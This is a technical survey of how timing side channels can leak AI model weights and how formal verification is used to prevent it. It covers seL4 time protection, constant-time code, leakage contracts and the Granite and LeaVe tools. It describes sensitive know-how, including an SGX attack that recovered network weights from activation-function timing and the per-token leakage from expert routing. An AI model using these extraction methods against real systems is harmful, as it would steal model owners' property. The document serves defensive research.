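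The proof covers every sequence of reads, writes and cache flushes that stays within *T*, but staying within *T* does not by itself rule out a leak. Suppose *T* contains addresses 1 and 2, both in A's partition. If the processor accessed address 1 first when another domain's secret bit was 0, and address 2 first when the bit was 1, the state of A's part of the cache could depend on the secret even though every access stayed inside the partition. The model therefore assumes that the order of accesses depends only on hardware state that the running domain may observe. Hardware that partitions its state correctly should satisfy this assumption, but a proof about the kernel cannot confirm that it does.

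If the specification did not record an access, *T* would be too small and the result would be worthless. To prevent this, the specification treats any access to an address outside *T* as a failure. seL4's refinement proofs have to show that the kernel never fails, so updating them for the new specification would also show that *T* is complete for the kernel objects it tracks. The team plans to add the kernel's own global variables at the lower levels of the proof, where their addresses first appear.

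In their main theorem, Buckley and colleagues prove that confidentiality also holds for a larger model, which includes caches and a clock, if seL4 with *T* added meets three conditions: it satisfies a slightly stronger version of its 2013 confidentiality property, keeps *T* inside *P* and carries out the domain switch correctly. Isabelle has checked this implication, but the conditions still need to be proved for seL4. The larger model sits outside seL4's existing proofs, which run to more than a million lines, so the team did not have to add caches to all of them. The theorem shows that the hardware state an attacker could observe during its turn contains no secrets, without modelling the attacker reading the cache.

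### A kernel access outside the partition

The eight-colour machine from the discussion of cache colouring can serve as an example of how the rule catches a leak. Its memory pages are numbered from 0, and a page's colour is the remainder when its number is divided by 8. A network-facing domain A owns colours 4 to 7, and the weight domain B owns colours 0 to 3. The policy lets information flow from A to B but not from B to A.

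When a prompt arrives, A wakes B with a notification, seL4's simple one-way signal. To handle the call, the kernel reads A's data on page 12, which has colour 4, and writes to B's notification object on page 17, which has colour 1. Counting in whole pages:

> *T* = {12, 17}, and page 17 is not in *P*

The condition *T* ⊆ *P* therefore fails, and the failure reflects a real leak. Whether page 17's data is still in the cache depends on what B did during its last turn. Suppose the kernel's write takes 40 cycles if the data is cached and 200 if it isn't. A then learns one bit about B by timing its own system call, and a Trojan in B could set that bit deliberately.

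Padding the call to its worst-case duration would hide the 160-cycle difference but would not close the channel. According to Buckley and colleagues, the kernel also accesses different addresses depending on whether B is ready to receive. Those accesses leave traces in the on-core caches, and A then keeps running without a flush. The team expects to need a separate kind of notification for signals between domains, and a more sophisticated model to verify it.

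If A instead signals one of its own threads, and the notification object is on page 21, which has colour 5, then *T* = {12, 21} and both pages are in *P*. The accesses can happen in any order and take any length of time, because their timing depends only on state that A may observe.

### Changes to the kernel

The formal work also exposed a weakness in the original design. Ge and colleagues' kernel read its shared data into the cache at each switch, but Buckley and colleagues found that no series of ordinary memory accesses can reliably put a cache into a known state unless one knows its replacement policy. They first believed that only a special flush instruction could solve the problem, but later found that almost all the shared data could be divided between domains. The only shared data left is a link to the next domain in the schedule, which the kernel always accesses in the same way.

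Other changes simplified the kernel. It now sets up the copies of itself at boot, according to a fixed configuration. It no longer copies its stack at each switch, because the stack's contents are always the same at that point.

The team tested the revised kernel on a RISC-V core with the fence.t instruction. A Trojan signalled by making a particular system call or doing nothing, and a spy timed the same call. When the two domains shared one copy of the kernel, the spy learned an average of 9.6 millibits from each timing. With separate copies, the figure fell to 0.1 millibits, no more than sampling error would produce.

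### The state of the seL4 proof in September 2026

The original plan was to update *T* as the kernel ran. Each memory read could then add an address to *T*, but thousands of lines of existing proof rely on the fact that reading memory changes nothing. Buckley and colleagues had foreseen this problem and developed rules for operations that change nothing except *T*.

These rules weren't enough. Sison reported at the seL4 Summit in September 2026 that more than 685 breakages remained after the group repaired some. About 245 were in the proofs of the kernel's basic invariants, 94 in the access-control proofs and 346 in the information-flow proofs. There would have been an unknown number more at the lower levels, where the C code accesses addresses that are not in the abstract specification.

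The team has therefore switched to a set of addresses that does not change as the kernel runs. It aims to prove, as an invariant, that references to kernel objects never point outside this set. Reading memory then leaves the specification's state unchanged, as the older proofs require. The approach builds on two UNSW honours theses, by Sai Nair and Thomas Liang.

| Part of the work | State in September 2026 |
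|---|---|
| Definition of time protection and theorem for a generic operating system | Finished in 2023 |
| Theorem extending a suitable kernel proof to caches and time | Finished in 2023, but conditional |
| Proof for seL4's abstract specification | Partial: connected to the 2023 theorem, with the static-set invariant still in progress |
| Refinement from the specification to the C code | Begun in a thesis, with most of the work still to do |
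| Time protection for the C code | Planned, and dependent on the refinement |
| Implementation of one-way communication | In progress |
| Proof for one-way communication | Planned |

In June, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) named refinement as the next step. Until that step is complete, there is no proof that seL4's C code, which is what runs, enforces time protection, even on a single core with ideal hardware.

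The specification, refinement and C proofs in the table also assume total isolation, a policy under which no domain may send anything to any other. A weight server cannot operate under this policy and needs the proof for one-way communication, which depends on an implementation that isn't finished. In his June slides, Sison points out that the receiver of a message can't wipe the shared buffer afterwards, because those writes would measurably change the sender's access times. The 2023 property can at least express the required policy, since it can permit a flow through a particular piece of memory while forbidding one through the cache.

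### The hardware promise behind the theorem

Even a finished proof would apply only to processors that meet its assumptions, and mainstream chipmakers do not promise that theirs do. Sison acknowledges that the proofs "rely entirely on a new hardware–software contract", and none of the x86 and Arm machines the group tested met it. A sceptic could fairly say that no processor sold for data centres meets the theorem's assumptions.

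The researchers reply that the proof shows exactly what a manufacturer would have to promise. The informal rule was that the operating system must be able to partition or reset all state that affects timing. Buckley and colleagues found that they also had to specify what each operation's duration may depend on:

- The time to flush the core may depend only on state within the core.
- The time to flush an address from a shared cache may depend only on what that cache holds of the same colour.
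- As far as the shared cache is concerned, the time to access an address may depend only on addresses that compete for the same cache space.

A chip could follow the informal rule and still violate these conditions. For example, flushing one domain's colours might take longer when another domain's colours are full. The flush would remove everything it should, but its duration would reveal something about the other domain.

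Sison also argues that the group's request is reasonable. Verifying software workarounds would require manufacturers to disclose an accurate model of how their caches replace data, whereas a flush instruction lets them keep such details private. The Cheshire platform already has the features the group asks for.

This answer is useful for designing a processor but not for choosing a server for model weights today, because on the chips available the premises are either false or impossible to check. Even for Cheshire, the kernel proof assumes that the hardware features behave correctly, and confirming this would require a separate proof about the circuits.

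## Constant-time programs and whether inference can be one

Time protection doesn't hide how long a program's own work takes. Cryptographers have long addressed this by writing programs whose timing cannot depend on the secret. They call such programs constant-time, although the running time may still vary with public information such as the length of a message.

### The leakage trace

The definition does not mention clocks. Instead, it lists the events in a program's execution that are likely to affect timing on real hardware. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, describe three kinds:

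- the outcome of each branch, which determines what code runs next
- the address of each memory access, which determines what ends up in the cache
- the inputs to each instruction whose duration varies with them, such as integer division on many processors

The leakage trace is the list of these events in order. Let trace(*w*, *x*) be the trace when the program runs with secret *w* and public input *x*, and let out(*w*, *x*) be the output it releases. The program is constant-time if:

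> for all *w*, *w′* and *x*: if out(*w*, *x*) = out(*w′*, *x*), then trace(*w*, *x*) = trace(*w′*, *x*)

This is the output-relative property of a weight server, with the trace in place of obs. Proving it requires no cycle counts. We can draw conclusions about real timing from the proof only if the processor's timing depends on nothing outside the trace, which requires a separate proof about the circuit.

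The condition on outputs permits some useful shortcuts. Almeida and colleagues give the example of a decryption function that checks whether a message is authentic and returns early if it isn't. That branch depends on the secret key, but the function reports the failure publicly anyway, so the early return reveals nothing new.

### A leaking function and a safe one

Almeida and colleagues illustrate the property with a function that copies *m* consecutive items out of an array of *n* items. The starting position *k* is secret, and the two lengths are public. The obvious version is:

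```
j = 0
for i = 0 to n − 1:
    if k ≤ i and i < k + m:
        out[j] = in[i]
        j = j + 1
```

The function leaks *k* because its trace depends on *k*, even though the loop always runs *n* times. For example, when *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the results of the "if" test are no, yes, yes, no if *k* is 1, and no, no, yes, yes if *k* is 2.

Removing the branch isn't enough. In a second version, the function writes to out[j] on every pass, using zero in place of any item outside the slice, and advances *j* only inside the slice. It therefore keeps writing to out[0] until it reaches position *k*, and someone watching the cache could see when the address starts to move. The safe version touches every output position on every pass:

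```
for j = 0 to m − 1:
    out[j] = 0
for i = 0 to n − 1:
    for j = 0 to m − 1:
        out[j] = out[j] OR (in[i] AND same(k + j, i))
```

Here "same" uses bit operations to produce all ones if its two inputs are equal and all zeros otherwise. The secret now affects only the data, and every branch and address depends only on *i*, *j*, *n* and *m*. The copy takes *n* × *m* steps instead of *n*, so copying 100 items out of 1,000 takes 100,000 steps.

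### Checking a program

The property relates two runs of a program, but most verification tools examine one run at a time. Almeida and colleagues' tool, ct-verif, handles this by merging two copies of the program into one. Each copy has its own variables, and the public inputs start out equal in both. The tool inserts a check before every branch that both copies will take the same direction, and a check before every memory access that both will use the same address. The original program is constant-time if these checks can never fail, which an automatic solver can try to prove.

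In the leaking copy function, the check before the "if" fails at *i* = 1 when *k* = 1 in one copy of the function and *k* = 2 in the other. In the safe version, the checks compare only loop counters and public lengths, which always match.

The merged program has no more paths to examine than the original, because the two copies must take the same path or fail. Merging two programs would normally multiply the number of paths. If a branch depends on released output, the programmer labels it, and ct-verif follows the two copies separately through that region. The largest cryptographic functions in one set of tests were about 20,000 lines long in ct-verif's internal language. For one of these, ct-verif took 39 seconds to build the merged program and 4 seconds to verify it.

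The prototype checks branches and addresses but not the inputs to variable-latency instructions. It analyses the compiler's intermediate code after most optimisation but before the final translation into machine instructions, so that translation could still introduce an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs.

A static analysis marks every value that could depend on a secret and rejects the program if a marked value reaches a branch, an address or a variable-latency instruction. This is simpler than comparing runs, but it may reject safe programs. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves that its analysis accepts only constant-time programs. The paper applies the analysis to machine code for the Salsa20 cipher and combines the result with a proof about a small processor.

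If a program is checked for constant time before compilation, the compiler has to preserve that property, and ordinary compilers may turn branch-free code into branches. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, cites several projects on this problem, including a C compiler with a formal proof that it preserves constant time. *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023) used verification to ensure that a compiler for WebAssembly, a portable code format, produces constant-time code for Arm processors. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes a compiler pass that enforces constant time. Its developers validated the pass on the AES cipher by measurement and static timing analysis, but they acknowledge that individual arithmetic instructions may still take a variable time.

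### Speculative execution and data-independent timing

The Spectre attacks showed that code with a secret-independent trace can still leak secrets on real processors, though programmers had assumed for years that it was safe. When a processor mispredicts a branch, it discards the results of the instructions it ran on the wrong path, but the data they loaded stays in the cache.

Reineke illustrates the problem with code like this:

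```
if t < size:
    y = A[t]
    z = B[y]
```

If an attacker supplies a *t* beyond the end of array A, the program skips both reads in the ordinary trace. But a processor that predicts that *t* is in bounds may read whatever lies beyond A, perhaps a model weight, and use it as an address in B. The attacker can then learn about that value from the cache.

Researchers responded with a stricter property, speculative constant time, which adds the events on wrongly predicted paths to the trace. Reineke lists several tools that look for violations, although the ones that explore a program path by path have trouble with large programs. For a weight server, the stricter property means checking considerably more code. Code that parses prompts needs checking if it shares an address space with the weights, even if it never uses them.

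Processor makers have also begun to guarantee that the time certain instructions take does not depend on the data they process. Arm's Data-Independent Timing (DIT) and Intel's Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT) provide this guarantee when software sets a mode bit. RISC-V's Zkt extension gives a similar guarantee without a mode bit.

According to Reineke, Intel's and RISC-V's guarantees still let timing depend on addresses, on constants written into the instruction and on how the instruction is encoded. None of the three instruction sets rules out timing differences due to speculation. How to express these guarantees precisely as leakage contracts is still an open research question. The makers introduced the guarantees for cryptography, so anyone relying on them for inference would have to confirm that they cover the floating-point instructions a model uses.

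### Dense matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices of weights by lists of numbers computed from the prompt. For a matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, the simplest program is:

```
for i = 0 to m − 1:
    total = 0
    for j = 0 to n − 1:
        total = total + W[i][j] × v[j]
    y[i] = total
```

Two runs with different weights but the same *m* and *n* both start with *i* = 0 and *j* = 0. The program changes these counters only by adding 1 or resetting them to 0, and its branches only compare them with *m* and *n*. The counters therefore agree at every step, and the branches go the same way in both runs.

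The addresses are also the same across the runs. If each weight takes 2 bytes and the matrix starts at address 1,000, then W[i][j] is at 1,000 + 2(*ni* + *j*). A matrix with 2 rows and 3 columns produces reads at 1,000, 1,002 and so on up to 1,010, whatever the weights are. Only "total" and *y* differ between the runs, and the program uses them only as data.

The same argument covers a stack of these layers, because each layer's result enters the next as data. It also covers faster programs that process the matrix in blocks, as long as the block sizes depend only on public dimensions. In a language model, some loops run more times when there are more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), but the client can count the tokens from the transcript. The server also uses each token to look up a row in a table. The row's address depends on the prompt or on released text, so it is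 harmless when the weights are the secret, though a co-tenant might learn something about another customer's prompt.

This leaves the inputs to variable-latency instructions. The calculation is constant-time if multiplication and addition always take the same time. Otherwise, the weights appear in the trace and the property fails. Some x86 processors, for example, take a different amount of time on "subnormal" numbers, which are extremely close to zero. An accelerator that skips multiplications by zero has a similar problem. Integer arithmetic isn't always constant-time either. Lau and colleagues note that HACL\*, a formally verified cryptographic library, assumes integer multiplication takes constant time, which is false on some Arm and older Intel-compatible platforms.

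### Operations that depend on the model's values

Developers often speed up inference by skipping work that a particular model or prompt doesn't need. Many of these optimisations make a branch or a memory address depend on the weights.

*Sparse kernels* are routines for matrices in which many weights are zero. A typical one stores only the nonzero weights and their positions, and uses each position to decide which input to read, so the addresses depend on the weights whatever the prompt. If rows can have different numbers of nonzero weights, the loop lengths also depend on the weights. Some formats fix the number, for instance at two in every group of four. This makes the loop lengths constant, but each group still has six possible arrangements, so the addresses can reveal up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits about every four weights. An operator could declare the positions public and keep only the values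 secret, but would have to state this in the specification.

Some models contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In *expert routing*, a small router scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. The addresses of the chosen experts depend on both the weights and the prompt. The released text doesn't determine these addresses, because two models can give the same answer using different experts. If a layer picks 2 of 8 experts, there are 28 possible pairs, so each choice reveals up to 4.8 bits, or up to about 154 bits per token over 32 such layers. A constant-time program would instead run all 8 experts and ignore the results of 6, which takes four times as much expert computation.

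*Early exit* means stopping after an intermediate layer if the prediction of the next token already seems reliable. This branch also depends on weights and prompt together. One model might exit with "Paris" after 20 layers and another after 30, so timing might reveal the exit point even though the text doesn't. Running the remaining layers anyway would remove the leak but also lose the time saved. The branch that ends an answer is as harmless as the early return in the decryption example, because its outcome is visible in the released text.

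*Accepting drafted tokens* is a less obvious case. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The server keeps the drafted tokens up to the first rejection and replaces the rejected one. If the draft is "the cat sat on" and "on" is replaced with "by", the server has accepted three words. The number accepted depends on the large model's weights and affects how quickly text arrives.

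But anyone who knows the draft can work out the same number by comparing it with the released text. This holds even when the large model chooses tokens at random, because under the usual sampling rule the replacement always differs from the rejected token. So if the draft depends only on public information, the dependence runs through released output, which the property allows. If the small model's weights are also secret, or if it takes internal values from the large one as input, the acceptance pattern can reveal something that the text doesn't.

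*Activation functions* are the nonlinear functions that a network applies between matrix multiplications. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and others use exponentials. A program may compute them with branches for different input ranges or look up the results in a table. The input is a sum of weights multiplied by values from the prompt, so the branch or table address depends on both. A client who chooses the prompt can make the branch or address reveal more about the weights.

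### Recovering weights through activation functions

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such a leak against a model inside an Intel SGX enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and protects even from the machine's operating system. The attacker controlled the operating system but had no physical access to the machine. The attacker also knew the program and the network's layout, and could choose the network's inputs.

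The attacker interrupted the enclave after every instruction to see which 4 KiB pages of memory it was using. This showed exactly how many instructions each activation function took, though it did not expose any weights or intermediate values. The exponential function in Intel's SGX library had 11 ways of returning, depending on its input, so the instruction count revealed the range that the input fell into. Enough of these observations determined the weights, even without the model's outputs.

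The main target was a small network that predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs. The team recovered all 1,200 parameters of its first layer, including 1,100 weights and 100 biases (constants that the network adds to the weighted sums). About 20 queries per parameter, or 24,000 for the layer, gave an average error of 0.8 percent. The full search took 55 queries per parameter, or about 66,000 for the layer, and reduced the average error to about 0.04 percent. Calibration took some additional queries. An earlier kind of attack, which trains a copy from the model's output probabilities, needed about 100 queries per parameter, though on different kinds of network.

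Some errors were much larger than the averages. At 20 queries per parameter, the worst error was about 450 percent, and an error of about 15 percent remained even after the full search. Spielman and colleagues suspect numerical problems with very small weights. They claim accuracy to more than five decimal places in the introduction but only three in the results section.

Deeper layers were harder because the attacker couldn't feed them arbitrary numbers. On a second, even smaller network, the team recovered the first layer but only partial information about the next, without the signs needed to solve for its weights. The experiment shows that an enclave can fail to protect weights even if its encryption works perfectly, but it doesn't show that anyone could extract a large model this way, because the team did not test transformers, the networks behind current language models.

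The underlying weakness was common. Spielman and colleagues found input-dependent memory access in PyTorch's sigmoid function, and in the exponential, sigmoid and softmax functions of TensorFlow's version for small devices. All four functions they checked in the main version of TensorFlow passed. Some functions were safe only by accident. ReLU in the small-device version had a branch when compiled without optimisation, but not at the default setting. PyTorch's softmax was safe only if the processor reported support for certain vector instructions, and a malicious operating system could falsify that report to an enclave.

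The main proposed fix, already used in cryptography, is to rewrite the functions so that no branch or memory address depends on a secret. Vector instructions help because they discourage branching, but they still need to be checked for variable latency. Limiting the range of inputs or the number of queries would make the attack harder, though these limits are proposed as extra precautions. Intel's AEX-Notify feature is designed to prevent the instruction-by-instruction interruptions, but it doesn't stop all leakage through page accesses, and enclaves have to opt in.

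### Constant-time inference code

No published neural-network inference program appears to have a machine-checked proof that it is constant-time. The closest work is *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues, 2026), which implements five activation functions for a small Arm processor. The paper notes that constant-time programming has received comparatively little attention in neural-network inference.

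The method resembles the safe copy function. For tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, the program always evaluates the same ratio of two polynomials. It then uses bit masks instead of a branch to choose between that result and the limiting value. Four other functions, including GELU, which is common in language models, use the same calculation. For ReLU, the calculation is a dummy that keeps an observer from telling which function is running.

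All five functions took exactly 108 cycles for every input the team tested between −500 and 500. The standard versions took about 12 cycles for ReLU, 221 for sigmoid and 403 for tanh. In 2018, *CSI Neural Network* warned that functions like sigmoid and tanh were difficult to make constant-time and might become much slower. Here, both became faster because the approximation takes less computation than the standard calculation. The tanh approximation was off by at most 0.0001 in a test between −8 and 8.

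Tyvodar and colleagues also tested random delays as an alternative. The average times still differed, at about 10.0, 12.4 and 14.5 microseconds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and an attacker could identify the function after about 2,000 measurements.

The team's evidence for the constant-time versions comes from measurements and inspection of the compiled code. It doesn't cover special floating-point values such as infinity, and the team warns that whole-program optimisation could reintroduce branches. *TENNOR* (2026) pursues a related goal for neural networks, oblivious execution, which hides secrets from someone who watches memory accesses.

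A constant-time proof for a dense model on an ordinary processor looks feasible. The loops have public lengths, and a tool like ct-verif reasons about a loop without unrolling it, so the proof for a model with billions of weights need not be much larger than for one with thousands. The proof would still depend on a hardware guarantee for floating-point arithmetic. It is less clear whether anyone has verified a GPU kernel, the kind of program that runs most inference in data centres. The tools and timing modes described here are for ordinary processors, so a GPU proof would also need a leakage contract for the GPU.

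## Contracts that state what a processor's timing may reveal

A constant-time proof rules out timing leaks on real hardware only if the processor's timing depends on nothing outside the leakage trace. A leakage contract makes this condition explicit by listing, for each kind of instruction, the information that may affect timing. Programmers keep secrets out of that information, and chip designers ensure that nothing else affects timing.

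Lau and colleagues use a contract of this kind for a small set of RISC-V instructions. Part of it looks like this:

| Instruction | What it adds to the leakage trace |
|---|---|
| Add | Only the fact that an addition took place |
| Branch if equal | Whether the two values are equal |
| Load or store | The memory address, but not the data |
| Multiply | Whether either operand is zero |

### The central implication

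Let *p* be a program, *x* its public inputs and *w* the secret. Let *μ* be the contents of the caches, branch predictors and other microarchitectural state when the program starts. The leakage trace, trace(*p*, *w*, *x*), has one entry per instruction. Finally, let cycles(*p*, *w*, *x*, *μ*) be what the attacker sees in each clock cycle, such as whether an instruction finished in that cycle. In this notation, Reineke's definition says that a processor satisfies the contract if:

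> for all *p*, *x*, *μ*, *w* and *w′*: if trace(*p*, *w*, *x*) = trace(*p*, *w′*, *x*), then cycles(*p*, *w*, *x*, *μ*) = cycles(*p*, *w′*, *x*, *μ*)

The trace is defined at the level of the instruction set, which does not model time, while the cycle count depends on the circuit. The implication therefore links a property a programmer can check to one an attacker can measure.

The contract also combines with a constant-time proof. A constant-time weight server produces the same trace for any two sets of weights that give the same answers. On a processor that satisfies the contract, runs with the same trace take the same number of cycles. The output-relative property therefore holds for an attacker who can see the clock.

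Both runs must start with the same *μ*. This is easy to arrange if the run begins when the machine is switched on. If another program has already used the weights on the same processor, the caches may differ between the two runs before *p* begins, so the system needs a reset such as fence.t.

### A multiplier that may skip zeros

The toy server introduced earlier multiplies a secret weight between 0 and 9 by the client's number. If the client sends 5, a weight of 0 adds "an operand is zero" to the trace, and any other weight adds "no operand is zero".

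The contract therefore allows multiplication by a weight of 0 to take a different time, but multiplications by weights 1 to 9 must all take the same time. A multiplier that takes 1 cycle for zero and 4 otherwise satisfies the contract. So does one that takes 1 and 3, or one that always takes 4. A multiplier that takes 2 cycles for weights up to 3 and 4 cycles for larger ones violates it, because weights 3 and 7 have the same trace but different timings.

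The toy server still leaks on a processor that satisfies the contract. Weights 0 and 7 give the same answer but different traces, so the program isn't constant-time under this contract. The programmer can identify the problem from the contract but still has to fix it.

### Why ordinary refinement is not enough

Engineers usually prove that a processor is correct by refinement, showing that the specification allows everything the circuit does. Such a proof can miss leaks when the specification allows more than one behaviour.

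For example, an instruction set normally requires a processor to take an interrupt between two instructions, but often leaves open which two. Suppose an interrupt arrives during instruction 10, and the specification allows the processor to jump to the handler after instruction 10 or 11. A designer could build a chip that jumps after instruction 10 if a secret bit is 0 and after instruction 11 if it is 1. The refinement proof would still succeed because the specification allows both behaviours, but anyone who can see when the handler starts could read the secret bit.

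The implication above doesn't catch this leak either. The two runs execute different instruction sequences, so their traces differ and the contract doesn't constrain their timing.

A hardware specification can't remove such open choices, as seL4's did, without dictating the design of the chip. Lau and colleagues keep the choices open but restrict what they may depend on. The difference lies in the order of "for every" and "there is":

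> ordinary refinement: for every *w*, there is a permitted choice *c* such that chip(*w*) = spec(*w*, *c*)
>
> Granite: there is a rule *d* such that, for every *w*, chip(*w*) = spec(*w*, *d*(public data))

For the leaking chip, ordinary refinement can select "after 10" for one value of the bit and "after 11" for the other. Granite requires a single rule that works for both values and doesn't depend on the bit. No such rule exists, so the proof correctly fails. A chip that always waits for instruction 11 passes. So does a chip that chooses between the two based on how full its instruction queue is, as long as the queue's length depends only on public data.

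### The leakage transformer

Granite, published in July 2026, is a method for proving that a circuit computes correctly and obeys its leakage contract. Its specifications don't say how many cycles anything takes. They require that three functions exist, each with access to different information:

- The *driver* decides when the specification moves forward and when it takes an interrupt. It sees only public inputs and the leakage trace so far.
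- The *leakage transformer* turns public inputs and the leakage trace into everything the attacker observes, cycle by cycle.
- The *witness* supplies values that the specification leaves undefined, such as what is on a data wire while the signal marking it as valid is off. It may depend on secrets, because the receiving component is supposed to ignore those values.

Writing LT for the leakage transformer, the security condition is:

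> for every *w*: cycles(*w*) = LT(public inputs, trace(*w*))

Because *w* affects the right-hand side only through the trace, two secrets with the same trace must give the same cycle count. A chip with a faster multiplier has a different LT, but the specification doesn't change. Nobody has to inspect or trust LT, because the proof only requires that such a function exist.

Lau and colleagues show that it exists by constructing one. They take a second copy of the processor, called a shadow, and fill its data memory with dummy values such as zeros. The shadow fetches the same instructions as the real processor. When an instruction reaches the execute stage, the shadow takes from the leakage trace anything that could affect timing, including branch outcomes and memory addresses. For example, if the real processor multiplies 7 by 5, the trace records that neither operand is zero, and the shadow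 multiplies two nonzero stand-ins.

The proof then shows that the shadow and the real processor always have the same timing. Since the shadow has no access to the secrets, the timing can't depend on them except through the trace. If a designer added a shortcut for small numbers, the real processor would sometimes finish before the shadow, and the proof would fail.

This method also covers speculation without a list of known attacks. The trace contains only instructions that the program really executes. If the processor mispredicted a branch and loaded from an address that depended on a secret, the trace would have no entry for the shadow to copy the address from. Any effect of that load on observable timing would make the proof fail, whether or not anyone had discovered the attack.

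### A proof built from parts

Proofs about whole processors quickly become unmanageable, because the number of possible states multiplies with each added component. Granite gives each component its own contract. The multiplier's contract, for instance, requires it to return correct products in the right order, and its timing may depend only on when other components used it and whether each request had a zero operand. The contract for memory lets response times depend on addresses but not on stored data.

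Because the proof for the whole processor uses only these contracts, a designer can replace the multiplier with any other that meets the same contract without redoing the proof for the rest of the processor.

Lau and colleagues verified a pipelined processor with four stages: fetch, decode, execute and write back. It predicts branches, handles interrupts and exceptions, and communicates with devices. They added the branch predictor to an earlier version in less than a day without changing the specification, but had to change it to add interrupts and exceptions. They also verified a different, three-stage design against essentially the same specification.

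The processor speculates much less than a server chip. It predicts which instructions to fetch next, but an instruction reaches the multiplier or data memory only after all earlier instructions have finished. Server chips commonly start loading data before earlier branches are resolved. Lau and colleagues include an example proof that permits such loads when their addresses and timing don't depend on secrets, but their main processor doesn't perform these early loads.

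The team also found a mistake in the contract itself. The usual constant-time rules do not treat writes to the registers that control interrupts as leaks. One of those registers holds the address of the interrupt handler, so its value determines which code the processor runs when an interrupt arrives. The team could not complete the proof until it added these writes to the trace. Earlier work on verified constant-time software for RISC-V did not uncover the mistake because it covered only the instruction set.

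### The Salsa20 proof

To connect the processor to real software, the team compiled an existing C program for the Salsa20 cipher with a standard RISC-V compiler. They treated the key, the message and the nonce (a number used once per message) as secret. Their static analysis accepted the compiled program in under a second. The result is a single theorem, checked by the Rocq proof assistant, that when this program runs on this processor, changing the secrets does not affect anything the attacker can observe in any clock cycle.

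The attacker in this theorem watches the control signals on the wires between the processor and its devices, which show when each message is sent or accepted. The data on those wires counts as secret.

Neither the compiler nor the leakage contract needs to be trusted. The analysis examines the compiler's output, and the contract is only an intermediate step between the program and the circuit, so an error in it would either make one of the proofs fail or leave the final theorem unaffected. The theorem still depends on Rocq, the definition of what the attacker sees, the models of memory and the outside world, and about 200 lines of code that translate the verified design into SystemVerilog, a standard language for describing circuits. The team confirmed that standard tools can turn the design into a configuration for a programmable chip, but did not build and test a complete system.

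Ideally, a weight server would have a theorem of this form, with weights in place of the cipher key. The software analysis would need considerable work first. It rejects every branch on a secret value, even if the program is about to release the outcome, so it would reject a server that stops when the model produces an end-of-answer token. The hardware theorem would allow such a server, since it compares any two secrets that have the same trace. The software analysis also steps through the program one instruction at a time, so its running time would grow with the number of weights. Apart from a simple idle loop, it can't handle programs that run forever, as servers do.

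The hardware proof has its own limits:

- The processor implements a minimal selection of RISC-V instructions. Lau and colleagues don't mention floating-point arithmetic, which most inference programs use.
- It runs one hardware thread, and the program can't modify its own instructions because instruction memory is read-only.
- Everything runs from one clock. The proofs rely on the circuit being deterministic, and it isn't clear how to extend them to parts of a chip that run on separate clocks.
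- The memory contract is an assumption. The team didn't verify a cache hierarchy.
- The attacker sees digital signals once per cycle. Power draw, timing differences within a cycle and physical attacks are all excluded.

Lau and colleagues regard separate clocks as a more fundamental obstacle than the small instruction set, the single thread or the read-only instruction memory.

### Proofs about one program on one device

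An alternative to using a contract is to prove properties of a particular program running on a particular chip. Lau and colleagues describe two earlier projects that did this. Notary (2019) is a device for approving transactions securely, and Parfait (2024) verified a specific program on PicoRV32, a minimal RISC-V core. Both projects proved functional correctness and confidentiality for the hardware and software together.

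Such a proof can give as strong a guarantee as the Salsa20 theorem, but it covers only the combination that was verified. With a contract, the hardware proof covers every program, and a new program needs only its own constant-time proof. Lau and colleagues also say that the methods used in Notary and Parfait don't offer a general way to develop and verify hardware and software separately. Separate verification matters for a weight server because its operator is likely to update the inference software more often than the processor.

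### Checking a contract against an existing design

Experts have to write Granite's proofs, but other researchers have built tools that automate more of the work. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023) presented one called LeaVe in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*. LeaVe tries to prove that a processor's register-transfer-level design satisfies a given contract. They used it to produce the first such proofs at this level, for three open-source RISC-V processors.

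LeaVe reasons about two copies of the processor whose leakage traces agree. It starts with a list of relationships that might always hold between the copies, for example that both have the same instruction in the decode stage. It discards any relationship that a single clock cycle could break, and repeats this until there are none left to discard. If the remaining relationships are enough to show that both copies finish instructions in the same cycles, the contract holds for runs of any length.

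A slow multiplication in the pipeline delays other instructions while it is in progress, but its entry in the leakage trace appears only when it finishes. LeaVe therefore looks a limited number of cycles ahead before it treats a timing difference as a violation.

Checking the most complex targets took less than 25 hours, partly because the method assumes that the processor computes correctly. If that assumption is wrong, secrets can leak. For example, an instruction meant to set a register to zero might leave a secret in it. A later multiplication could then take a time that depends on the secret, although the program's trace shows no such dependence. Wang and colleagues proved that correctness and leakage can be checked separately and the results combined. For a simple two-stage processor, this reduced the checking time from 33 hours to less than 2.

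A result from LeaVe therefore guarantees that the design obeys the contract if a separate proof shows that it computes correctly. Lau and colleagues know of no project that has combined two such proofs into one theorem. They also note that tools of this kind typically assume there are no interrupts, which leaves the problem of secret-dependent choices out of the model.

### Working out the contract automatically

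LeaVe needs somebody to write the contract, which requires detailed knowledge of the chip. A contract is false if it lists too little, and rules out safe programs, though still true, if it lists too much. Reineke gives the example of a divider that takes 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. A contract that exposes the whole divisor is true, but a programmer who followed it could never divide by a secret. A contract that exposes only whether the divisor is 0 or 1 is also true, and much more useful.

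Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*, automated the writing of contracts with a tool called LeaSyn. The user supplies a list of possible leaks. LeaSyn simulates many pairs of short programs and selects the entries that account for every timing difference in the simulations while exposing as little else as possible. It then searches for a counterexample, meaning a timing difference that the contract doesn't account for. For the divider, LeaSyn might first propose a contract that exposes only whether the divisor is 0. The search would find that divisors of 1 and 5 take different times, and LeaSyn would add "whether the divisor is 1". When it finds no more counterexamples, it uses LeaVe to prove that the contract holds for runs of any length.

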